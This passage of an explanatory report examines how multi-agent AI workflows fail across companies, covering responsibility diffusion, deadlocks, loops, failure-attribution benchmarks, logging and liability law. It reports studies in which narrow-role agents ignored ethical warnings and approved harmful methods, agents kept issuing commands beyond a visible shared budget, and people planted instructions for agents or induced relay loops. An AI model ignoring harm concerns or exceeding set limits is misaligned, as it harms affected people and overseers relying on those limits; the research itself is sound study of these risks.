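| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | −1 | +11 |

A higher figure is not better in every respect, because catching more cases usually meant paying for more treatment.

Responsibility could lapse at two points. Some coders tested only their own part and never saw how many patients the finished program missed. Others saw the problem but ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. A single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the basic team, averaged over the five models. The difference fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

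That is good evidence of diffusion, but it doesn't prove that the lapses caused the difference, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The language model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The coders were instructed to complete one part each, so they stayed within that part partly because they were following instructions.

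Results were weaker on the second task, a program for recommending news articles. Teams again recommended more misinformation than single agents, but the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the difference, and that share could be due to chance. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one. A company therefore can't use a model's team results on one task to predict its team results on another.

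Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. In some teams, a coder could not finish a task until a reviewer approved it, but this didn't close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either. One possible reason is that reviewers saw the work one part at a time, while the danger appeared only in the assembled program.

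The manager made one coder the safety lead, who could change any file and was responsible for the safety of the finished program. The manager also wrote the safety document, before dividing the work, to set out what the whole program had to achieve. Combining the two worked best on both tasks. On the news task, however, the lead alone improved the team's average safety score by only 1.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. Every team already had a project manager as its coordinator, so having a coordinator did not by itself make anyone responsible for safety.

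Every agent in a team used the same model, so these lapses don't require different vendors. The experiment can't show whether a vendor boundary would make them worse. A boundary would make the best remedy harder to apply, since a safety lead from one company usually couldn't edit another company's files.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) examines a related effect, in which agents reason less independently when they work with others. Its theory includes two factors that could matter when a workflow combines agents from different vendors: the authority of the other agents and how closely related their models are. But these factors concern how agents reach an answer, not which agent acts on it.

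### Whether agents can settle it by talking

The comparison with people is limited because people can telephone one another to ask who is in charge, though this didn't prevent either disaster. At 21:33:24, about two minutes before the Überlingen collision, a warning system alerted a controller in Karlsruhe to the danger. The controller tried to call Zurich, where work on the control centre's systems was under way, but couldn't get through. Zurich's direct lines to neighbouring centres were down until 21:34:37. Karlsruhe called three more times after that, but nobody in Zurich answered. On HealthCare.gov, CMS and its contractors discussed the need for an integrator several times without settling who would do the job.

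Agents usually have a communication channel too. In the sepsis experiment, a group chat restored nearly all of the lost safety for Mythos Preview, less than half for Opus 4.7 and none for Opus 4.6. Stronger models may therefore be better at using such a channel, but five models from one vendor are too few to establish a trend. The project manager also opened each chat with a summary of who was doing what, so the agents did not have to notice that responsibilities were unclear.

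A channel helps only if agents use it, and neither the leads in the cross-boundary study nor the specialists in EAIR reliably asked for the information they needed. Even when agents do discuss responsibility, their statements may not predict what they will do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs making risky decisions and found that the agents' judgments about who was responsible had little connection with how far they compromised. The agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people do, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between people. The study didn't test promises to carry out a task, but its result is still a reason to check that the sales agent has cancelled the order instead of relying on its message that it will.

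A person on the telephone can also often find someone with the authority to decide. The sales agent might agree that the order should be cancelled but have no authority to cancel it, and the orchestrator may have no way to reach the supplier's manager. Even if both agents have authority, they need time to agree. They have several hours on Thursday morning, but the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the TCAS instruction and the collision. For decisions that must be made that quickly, the BFU recommended a fixed order of priority. The manufacturer and supplier could do the same for late deliveries by agreeing in advance that only the orchestrator may cancel.

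## Workflows that fail although every agent does its job

A workflow can stop even when the rules about who acts, and when, are clear. Suppose the supplier's sales agent releases pumps from stock only after payment, because some customers never pay. The manufacturer's payment agent pays only after the supplier confirms the release, because some suppliers never deliver. Both rules are sensible and both agents understand every message, but each agent waits for the other to act first, so the order never goes through.

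This is a deadlock, in which each agent waits for something that only the other can provide. Unlike in the late-delivery case, where either agent was free to cancel, neither agent here can go first without breaking its own rules. The failure is emergent in the strict sense, because testing each agent alone would not reveal it. The tester would play the other side and supply the payment or the confirmation.

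Companies that don't trust each other have long avoided this deadlock with a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay once the seller presents the shipping documents. The manufacturer and supplier could use one, or agree on a deposit, but their agents can't do either unless their rules allow it.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models avoid deadlocks in a classic puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. A run counted as a deadlock if every fork was taken and nobody could eat, or if the group had not finished after 30 turns.

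Without messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%; three other models fell in between. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. Gemini's deadlock rate fell to zero when the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each move, or when the prompt told neighbours to start with opposite forks. One round of messages made almost no difference. Taking turns also solved the problem for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of those runs, mainly because it kept choosing to wait.

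The results are for one model at a time. Mixing models might help in this puzzle, since identical agents are more likely to reach for the same fork at the same moment. Mixing would not help in the pump purchase, where the deadlock comes from the two companies' rules.

### Loops

Other workflows fail because they never stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 researchers tried to break a group of agents. Someone got two agents they didn't own to relay each other's messages, and the agents kept replying for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The loop was deliberate, so the case doesn't show how often loops start by accident.

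Agent frameworks usually offer a limit on the number of turns, but developers can leave it out or put it in the wrong place. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit in 47 of them. One program kept calling its model as long as each reply contained a request for another web search.

Such a loop is an ordinary fault that a scanner can find when it is in one project's code, but it can be harder to find when it runs between two companies' agents. Suppose the orchestrator and the sales agent each stop after 20 turns on a task, but each treats an incoming message as a new task. Every reply resets the count, so the conversation never ends even though both limits work.

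Agents can also keep delegating a task without doing any of it, each passing the whole task to the next. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing what an agent keeps in its context, guards against this by requiring each nested delegation to hand over less than the caller's whole task, so the chain has to end. If the next agent belongs to another vendor, its harness must enforce the same rule.

Two agents can also keep undoing each other's changes. The orchestrator sets the delivery date in a shared record to Friday because the factory needs the pumps then. The freight agent changes the date to Monday because it waits until its lorries are full, and the orchestrator changes it back.

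Loops between separately owned programs have caused absurd results before. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other at 1.27 times its rival's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Neither program used a language model, and each followed its own rule correctly.

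### Clashes between telephone features

Telephone engineers studied this kind of failure for decades under the name *feature interaction*. A feature is an optional addition to the basic service, such as call waiting or call forwarding. In *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, Turner and Magill (2013) explain that features may not cooperate fully because developers can design and test them independently.

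Suppose a customer has both call waiting and call forwarding for when the line is busy, and a second call arrives during a conversation. Call waiting should announce the call to the customer, and call forwarding should send it elsewhere. Whichever feature handles the call, the other doesn't do what the customer expected.

The clash can also involve two customers. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which Alice has blocked outgoing calls to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the network must either connect Alice to a blocked number or ignore Bob's forwarding.

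*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a feature that waits until two phones are free and then calls both. If Alice and Bob each use it to reach the other, both attempts can start together, block each other, fail and restart after the same interval, even though both phones are otherwise free. Zave also stresses that some interactions are useful. Engineers may want a rule that gives one feature priority over another, for example, and that rule is itself an interaction.

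Clashes were common even among a few features. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight popular ones. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 interacted, some in more than one way. For n features, the numbers of pairs and of all combinations of two or more are

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

combinations = 2ⁿ − n − 1

A company could test all 190 pairs of 20 features, but there are 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. At one minute each, testing every combination once would take almost two years. Even that would not be enough, because the result can depend on the order of events and on which customer has which feature. With agents, a vendor's update can also make earlier results obsolete.

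### What detection achieved

Calder and colleagues reviewed three ways of dealing with the clashes. Software engineers mostly used filtering, in which a cheap first check discards unlikely combinations so that people can study the rest. Other researchers wrote formal models. If feature F₁ has property φ₁ on its own and feature F₂ has property φ₂, they asked whether the combined system still has both:

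F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂

If it doesn't, the features clash. The number of states to check grew so quickly that few projects could check them all.

The third approach dealt with clashes during the call. A program called a feature manager detected when two features reacted to the same event and chose between them, or the features negotiated. Many such systems ended the call, which does far less harm than cancelling an order for 200 pumps. Another system tried out the possible responses and rolled them back, which is hard to do with a payment or an email.

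Calder and colleagues found few operational systems that used these run-time methods, even after a decade of research. Most published tests looked for clashes that researchers already knew about, although entrants in two contests found unexpected ones. Formal models had helped researchers understand the problem but had not solved it. Telephone companies may have had more success than the papers show, since they seldom disclosed their methods.

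Features clashed even on a single vendor's equipment, but having several vendors removed some ways to find and fix the clashes. A company may not know which other features exist, and it can't see how they work or change them. Calder and colleagues therefore expected analysis before launch to remain useful mainly within one company's products. They expected that clashes between different companies' features would have to be handled while the services were running, with little information. They were more hopeful about negotiation, because newer networks let services exchange messages directly, as agents can.

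### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for anyone to intervene. In a nuclear power plant, Perrow's main example, several small faults can combine and spread before the operators understand them.

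Perrow also thought the two properties required opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling calls for central control and strict procedures, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company that ran a nuclear plant, all of which had few serious accidents. During busy periods on the carriers, decisions depended on expertise rather than rank, and even junior crew could stop flight operations if they saw a danger. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes.

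The dispute was never clearly settled. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in a 1993 study of American nuclear weapons and found enough near-accidents to side mostly with Perrow. Leveson and colleagues later objected that some of the reliable organisations ran systems that were less complex or less tightly coupled than the Berkeley group assumed.

The coupling in the pump purchase is partly a choice. If the payment agent waits a day between approval and payment, somebody has time to notice that the two bills exceed the limit. The habits of the reliable organisations would be harder to copy. An aircraft carrier's crew trains together under one navy, while the four vendors and three principals have no common training and would need an agreement before they reported mistakes to one another.

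### When correct decisions don't fit together

Perrow's properties are matters of degree. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, instead gives an exact condition for when agents can be sure of acting correctly. Let y be everything the agents can see, and let C(x) be the set of valid actions in situation x. They can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every y,

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all situations x in which they would see y

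In other words, all the situations that look the same to the agents must have at least one valid action in common.

Suppose the payment agent sees only an approved freight invoice for €2,100. It should pay if the pumps cost €47,000 but refuse if they cost €48,500, because the total would then exceed €50,000. The agent sees the same freight invoice in both cases, so however well it reasons, it will make the wrong decision in one of them unless it can also see the pump invoice.

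If refusing were valid in both situations, the agent could always act correctly by refusing. Similarly, waiting never breaks either deadlocked agent's rules, so both act correctly while the workflow makes no progress.

More information doesn't prevent a second kind of failure, in which decisions that agree in pairs can't all be true together. Suppose a fitting company, a crane company and the haulier each have an agent that books a day for the pump installation:

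- The fitters need the crane, so both must come on the same day.
- The crane unloads the lorry, so both must come on the same day.
- The yard has no room for the fitters' van and the lorry together, so they must come on different days.

Any two of these rules can be satisfied together, but not all three. If each pair of agents checks only whether suitable dates exist, every check passes. Once all three agents have fixed their dates, at least one pair will disagree, so comparing firm bookings would reveal the problem. Heng uses an older result from database theory to show that pairwise checks of possible plans are always enough only when the overlaps between agents form a tree, with no loops. For other arrangements, no fixed group size is enough, because a contradiction may appear only in a larger group.

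### Experiments on shared information and budgets

Heng tested the missing-information condition by giving a model logs of 60 changes that three teams had made to one setting and asking it to name the current version. The model succeeded on all 40 tasks when it could see the last change, but on only 12 to 17 when that change was hidden, close to the one in three expected from guessing. More reasoning, a second agent as a reviewer, and a vote over five answers didn't significantly help. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40 out of 40.

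Another experiment gave a team a shared budget of 20 commands.

| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded the budget |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that could see the running count | 4 of 5 |
| Harness that refused further commands after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 for two roles | 0 of 5 |

The second row only partly fits this section, because an agent that can see that the budget is spent and issues another command is ignoring a limit. Still, the result shows that telling agents about a shared limit may not be enough. A guard that enforces the limit also has to track the right total. In an earlier set of runs, the guard tracked a different one and made no difference.

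In a third experiment, agents matched terms between several vocabularies, and each agent saw only one pair. Their combined results wrongly merged different terms in 9 of 40 tasks. Checks on each pair found none of these errors, while a check on the whole set found all nine. Repairing the errors also removed some correct matches, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

In a customer service task, Heng also reversed a change after the agent had made it, as the freight agent did with the delivery date. Agents with ordinary rule checks scored 0.07 out of 1 because they treated the job as finished. When the harness monitored the change and notified the agent of the reversal, the agent restored the change in all 15 runs. The reversals were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

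All the agents in these experiments ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. Heng repeated the hidden-change test on two Claude models with similar results, but never mixed vendors in one team. The mathematical condition holds for any vendor's agents. Separate ownership affects the remedies, because a harness can refuse a command only if the agent works through it, and no single harness controls both the supplier's and the manufacturer's agents. Quotas are easier to use across companies. The manufacturer could allow €47,500 for pumps and €2,500 for freight and check each bill separately, but money left over from one quota couldn't be spent on the other.

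### How dividing a task can hide its harm

A workflow can also reach its goal while causing harm that most of its agents never consider. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. Ten were consultancy projects based on conduct that US regulators had acted against, such as discriminatory lending that increased a bank's profits. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. The other two tasks were the sepsis and news programs that Srinivasan and colleagues also used.

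A language model graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics, meaning how well they followed the published principles Anthropic uses to train its models. The software tasks had direct measures, such as cost and missed sepsis cases. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
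|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis program | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News program | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

Single agents refused consultancy projects more often than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But most of the ethics gap between teams and single agents remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals for Opus 4.1. It fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

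The transcripts suggest that dividing the work contributed. A single agent saw the whole project and considered its ethics. In a team, a manager split the project into parts, and a concern that the manager didn't write into a part tended to disappear. In the bank project, one agent could list areas with high default rates, another could set loan prices by area and a third could estimate the profit. Each part looks like routine analysis, but together they could produce discriminatory lending.

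Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow roles ignored the concerns and sometimes stopped emailing the agents that raised them. In one news run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation. The agent that reviewed it had built a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal anyway. These cases are not emergent failures in the strictest sense, because an agent that ignores a warning has arguably not done its job.

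Every team used a single model, so the harm doesn't depend on mixing vendors, but it did vary by model. Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, while the two GPT models showed no consistent one. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two tasks, but the improvement didn't last. Srinivasan and colleagues tested newer models under somewhat different rules and found a large sepsis gap again.

None of these experiments divided a harmful task between companies. When a task is divided that way, an agent might be unable to see beyond its own part, because a company may have good commercial reasons not to tell a supplier's agent what the rest of the project is for. An agent asked only for default rates by area can't tell whether they are for a harmless market study or a plan for discriminatory lending, however carefully it considers the ethics.

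## Finding the cause of a failure and deciding who is liable

After a failure, the companies involved need to know what caused it, both to fix the workflow and to settle who pays. Suppose the haulier needs two lorries for the 200 pumps, and the manufacturer pays €4,200 for transport instead of €2,100:

1. On Monday the freight agent quotes "€2,100, two lorries", meaning €2,100 for both.
2. The orchestrator records a price of €2,100 per lorry.
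3. On Friday the freight agent reports that both lorries have delivered.
4. The payment agent multiplies the recorded price by two and pays €4,200. The pumps cost €45,000, so the total is under the €50,000 limit and no check fails.

An accountant notices the overpayment a month later. The payment agent's log shows where the money left, but that agent did its calculation correctly. The manufacturer can trace the price back to the orchestrator and the quote it received, but can't see the haulier's price list or the instructions behind the freight agent's wording. The haulier can see both, but can't see what the orchestrator did with the quote. Possibly only the vendors know which model versions were running that Monday.

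Running the workflow again may not reveal what caused the failure. Vendor A could have replaced the orchestrator's model since then, and even the same model can read a quote differently the second time, because its output is usually partly random. If the orchestrator gets the price right on the rerun, that doesn't prove it got the price right originally.

### Automatic failure attribution

Researchers have tried to automate the search for a cause. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake that settled the outcome. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

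Newer methods are much better at finding the cause of a failure. *DeFA* (2026) has a model link each step to the earlier steps it took information from, and then compare the possible causes. In one run, an agent fetched a correct table of film rankings, but another agent overlooked a film in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. By following the links, the method identified the misreading as the cause, rather than the search or the final answer.

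Other teams have built harder or larger collections of failures. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered long runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a collection that records what each agent received as well as what it produced. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to some point and then planted an error in each. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared many systems on several of these collections. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank log entries by their wording.

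| Collection | Failed runs | Best step accuracy in these studies | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 52.7% | *DeFA* |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 38.4% | Su and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | 24.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326, with planted errors | 90.9% (text runs only) | Duan and colleagues |

The 90.9% result is weak evidence about real disputes, because planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. The same program, retrained on TraceElephant's natural failures, found the right step in only 27.1% of them. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 70% of the planted errors but only 10% of the decisive steps in the hand-built part of Who&When.

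Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step where it occurred. On the three collections without planted errors, the best methods identified the right agent in roughly 54% to 72% of runs. That may help a company decide which vendor to call, but it is weak evidence for holding that vendor liable.

Finding the cause of a failure is still difficult with a stronger model. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used handoffs to select which parts of a log to read. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method identified the responsible agent in 69.6% of Who&When cases and the step where the error occurred in 46.2%, even though the model also received the correct answers to the original tasks. Errors are much harder to locate in long runs. *DeFA* found the step in only 17.2% of Who&When runs with 33 or more steps.

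In long runs, the cause often lies well before the visible harm. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 48 steps between the decisive mistake and the end of the run. But on some existing benchmarks, always blaming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time, according to a finding cited in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026). *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how far a method beats such a guess.

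People also disagree about which agent and step caused a failure. Before the TraceElephant annotators discussed their differences, their agreement scores were 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure.

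Which agent gets blamed can depend on how responsibility is defined. Chen and colleagues blame an agent that was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it. Under that rule, the payment agent caused the overpayment if its job included comparing the price with the quote. Otherwise, the blame goes back to the orchestrator's reading or the freight agent's wording. A different vendor built each of the three agents, so each vendor has a reason to prefer a different definition.

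### Testing a suspected cause

Canale and Soulis avoided relying on annotators' opinions. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, restored it to the moment before a suspected mistake and replaced one action. The same agent then continued five times. They also repeated the original action five times, in case the agent would have recovered anyway. The score was

repair = (success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action)

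If four of five runs succeed with the correction and one of five succeeds without it, the score is 60 percentage points. The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points across 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. An action can make a run succeed without correcting its earliest mistake, so even this test may not answer the question a court would ask.

It also depends on restoring everything the agent could access. To test the freight quote this way, the haulier would have to restore its booking system to its state on that Monday, and the vendors would have to keep the old models available.

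### Investigating with incomplete logs

None of these benchmarks limited the investigator to one company's logs. Chen and colleagues came closest when they removed the agents' inputs and the details of the system's setup. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% for identifying the faulty step. The investigator could still read every agent's output, which is more than the manufacturer would have. Chen and colleagues also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone.

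Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect with agent-to-agent protocols in *Agent-Canary-Mas*. They had one participant misuse A2A or one of two similar protocols, for example by claiming an approval it could not give, and then tried to identify that participant from the protocols' own logs. Their score, which falls with missed culprits and wrongly blamed agents, averaged 29.7%. It rose to 95.5% when they used evidence linking each message to the agent that used it and the action that followed.

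That gap is good evidence that ordinary protocol logs lack the links an investigator needs. But the culprits acted deliberately and the researchers had prepared the scenarios, so the figure would probably be below 95.5% for an honest misunderstanding about lorries. *DeFA* provides some evidence that links also help with ordinary failures. When its final model was given the same candidate steps without the links between them, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

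### The broken attribution chain

Reid and colleagues use the term *broken attribution chain* for a failure whose records nobody can join across organisations, even if each company has logged its own agents perfectly. They propose that each company keep its own section of the record, linked to the others by a shared system of identities. Each company signs its section, and participants can detect later changes.

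*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields that an A2A server should log, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes several more. Reid and colleagues also want both agents to acknowledge the terms in a structured message before they commit. For the overpayment, these records would help as follows:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| One workflow ID in every message | Which entries in each company's log concern this delivery |
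| The ID of each task and of the task that led to it | How the quote led to the recorded price and then the payment |
| Verified identities of the calling and receiving agents | Which company's agent sent the quote |
| Model and time | Which model read the quote on Monday |
| Permissions used and outcome | Whether the payment agent had authority to pay €4,200 |
| Tool used and a hash of its input | Whether the amount a company later discloses is the one its agent used |
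| Terms both agents acknowledged | Whether they had agreed on €2,100 in total or per lorry |

A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. In the proposed infrastructure, each log entry also contains the hash of the previous one:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If the haulier altered Monday's quote, every later hash would change. But the haulier holds its own signing key, so it could recalculate the hashes and sign the whole log again. To detect this, the manufacturer would need its own copy of an earlier hash. The two agents could exchange hashes at each handoff. A signature also can't prove that an event happened. Reid and colleagues point out that it shows only that a company has committed itself to the record.

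*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose agents helped check customers' identities. Their MCP logs were good enough for debugging, but auditors could not connect them to a particular customer's case. The institution made a case ID compulsory in every tool call, which meant updating the tools that didn't accept one. Auditors could then reconstruct the full chain of calls. A single institution can order such a change, but the manufacturer would have to persuade the haulier and the haulier's vendor to make it.

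Even a common ID wouldn't record what the parties agreed to. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of agents dealing with businesses, finds that existing agent interfaces lack a shared record of proposals, authority and decisions. Eon added provenance fields that filled a similar gap, but only between systems it owned.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) embeds traces in the generated text so that an investigator can tell without logs which agent wrote a passage. This might identify the agent that wrote "per lorry", but it wouldn't show what that agent had read.

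### Whether an agent's promise binds a company

Most legal systems don't treat a software agent as an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. A company therefore usually can't get out of an agreement by blaming its software.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Under section 10, if both companies agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, the one that did can sometimes cancel an erroneous message that the other would have caught by following the procedure. Section 10 also protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a machine, but this doesn't help when there is a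 machine on each side.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

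The closest decided case involving two programs is Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, in favour of a trader, B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. A majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the contracts. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, and found that the programmer had not known of the other side's mistake. That approach works poorly for language models, because nobody writes a rule for each offer an agent might accept.

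In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Its general rule attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. An optional provision protects a party from an action it could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

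Under these rules, the manufacturer's claim would depend heavily on the messages. If they show a price of €2,100 for both lorries, the manufacturer overpaid and should normally be able to recover the excess. If the orchestrator replied "€2,100 per lorry" and the freight agent confirmed, the haulier could argue that the agents had agreed on the higher price.

### European duties and product liability

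The EU AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, mostly for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must generally cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, covering the information and technical access it needs from them. Suppliers of some free and open-source components are exempt.

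The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. It does not require two companies to make sure their logs can be combined.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so whether the duties bind a company in December 2026 depends on that amendment. An ordinary pump purchase is unlikely to be high-risk. The Act imposes fines but has no rules for how a court should divide a loss.

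Compensation comes from other laws, including the new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes several changes that suit failures between agents:

- Software is a product, so a vendor can be liable for a defective agent. Open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.
- A court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones.
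- The makers of a defective component and of the product containing it can both be liable. A victim can claim the full amount from either.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

The manufacturer couldn't use the directive to recover its €2,100. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. The directive would matter if a faulty pump controller injured someone after two agents had misunderstood its safety settings.

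In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. National contract and negligence law therefore still governs most disputes between companies.

### Who should bear the loss

The simplest rule is that the deploying company pays. That company chose to use the agent, set its spending limit and benefits from the savings, and a trading partner knows whom to claim from. *Moffatt* is consistent with this rule. But the manufacturer can't inspect vendor A's model or block an update, so making it pay does little to prevent a mistake that only the vendor could have corrected.

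Making the vendor pay puts the cost on the company that can fix a fault for every customer at once. US courts have begun to consider direct claims against vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants for employers. The court accepted that Workday could be the employers' legal agent but did not decide whether it had discriminated. Holding a vendor liable is more difficult when the failure is emergent, meaning that every product met its specification. The freight agent's vendor may never have known that an orchestrator would read the agent's quotes, and it might respond to liability by forbidding such connections.

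An integrator is in a better position to prevent these failures, because it can test the agents together. A company in this role would have had good reason to check how "two lorries" affected the price. However, many workflows have no integrator, and a large project can leave the role unfilled, as happened with HealthCare.gov. When agents find each other through a directory, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

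Under joint liability, the victim doesn't have to reconstruct the failure. The victim claims from any responsible company, and that company seeks contributions from the others, which gives them all a reason to preserve their logs. But the richest company may pay for a careless partner's mistake, and the companies still have to divide the loss using the same incomplete records.

Joint liability seems the fairest of these rules for an injured outsider, who never chose the vendors and can't demand better logs beforehand. Companies that trade with each other can agree in advance on who pays if they can't establish the cause. Reid and colleagues recommend clauses that settle which interpretation of a disputed message prevails, so that the companies don't reach a stalemate, each insisting that its own agent acted correctly. A vendor that doesn't sign the agreement would still owe only what its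 licence provides, and software licences commonly cap damages.

### Incidents on the public record

There is little public evidence of failures between different vendors' agents in production. Of the two leading cases on automated promises, one involves a chatbot talking to a person and the other involves trading programs that followed fixed rules. Eon's production problems involved its own agents at both ends. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an unauthorised purchase between two companies' agents. The buyer's agent checks its $20,000 limit only once, at the start of several days of negotiation. The company it acts for then halves the limit, but the agent closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

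A risk assessment counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. This shows that people try to exploit links between separately owned agents, but the count doesn't measure how many attempts succeeded or how often such agents fail without an attacker.

The lack of cases likely has several causes. Few companies had connected their agents to other companies' agents by mid-2026. When agents are connected, a misunderstanding such as the freight overpayment looks like an ordinary billing dispute, which the accounts departments can settle privately. Neither company has to publish it, and each may have too little of the record to recognise that the agents caused it. The small number of public incidents therefore doesn't show that these workflows are safe. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies sharing an agent environment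 require one another to report incidents, since a failure that starts with one company's agent may surface only in another's accounts.

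## What interoperability standards prevent and what they leave open

A shared task ID and a record of agreed terms would have helped explain the €4,200 freight bill, but only if every company's agent recorded them the same way. An interoperability standard can make that happen. It is a published set of rules that lets vendors build compatible agents without first negotiating with each other.

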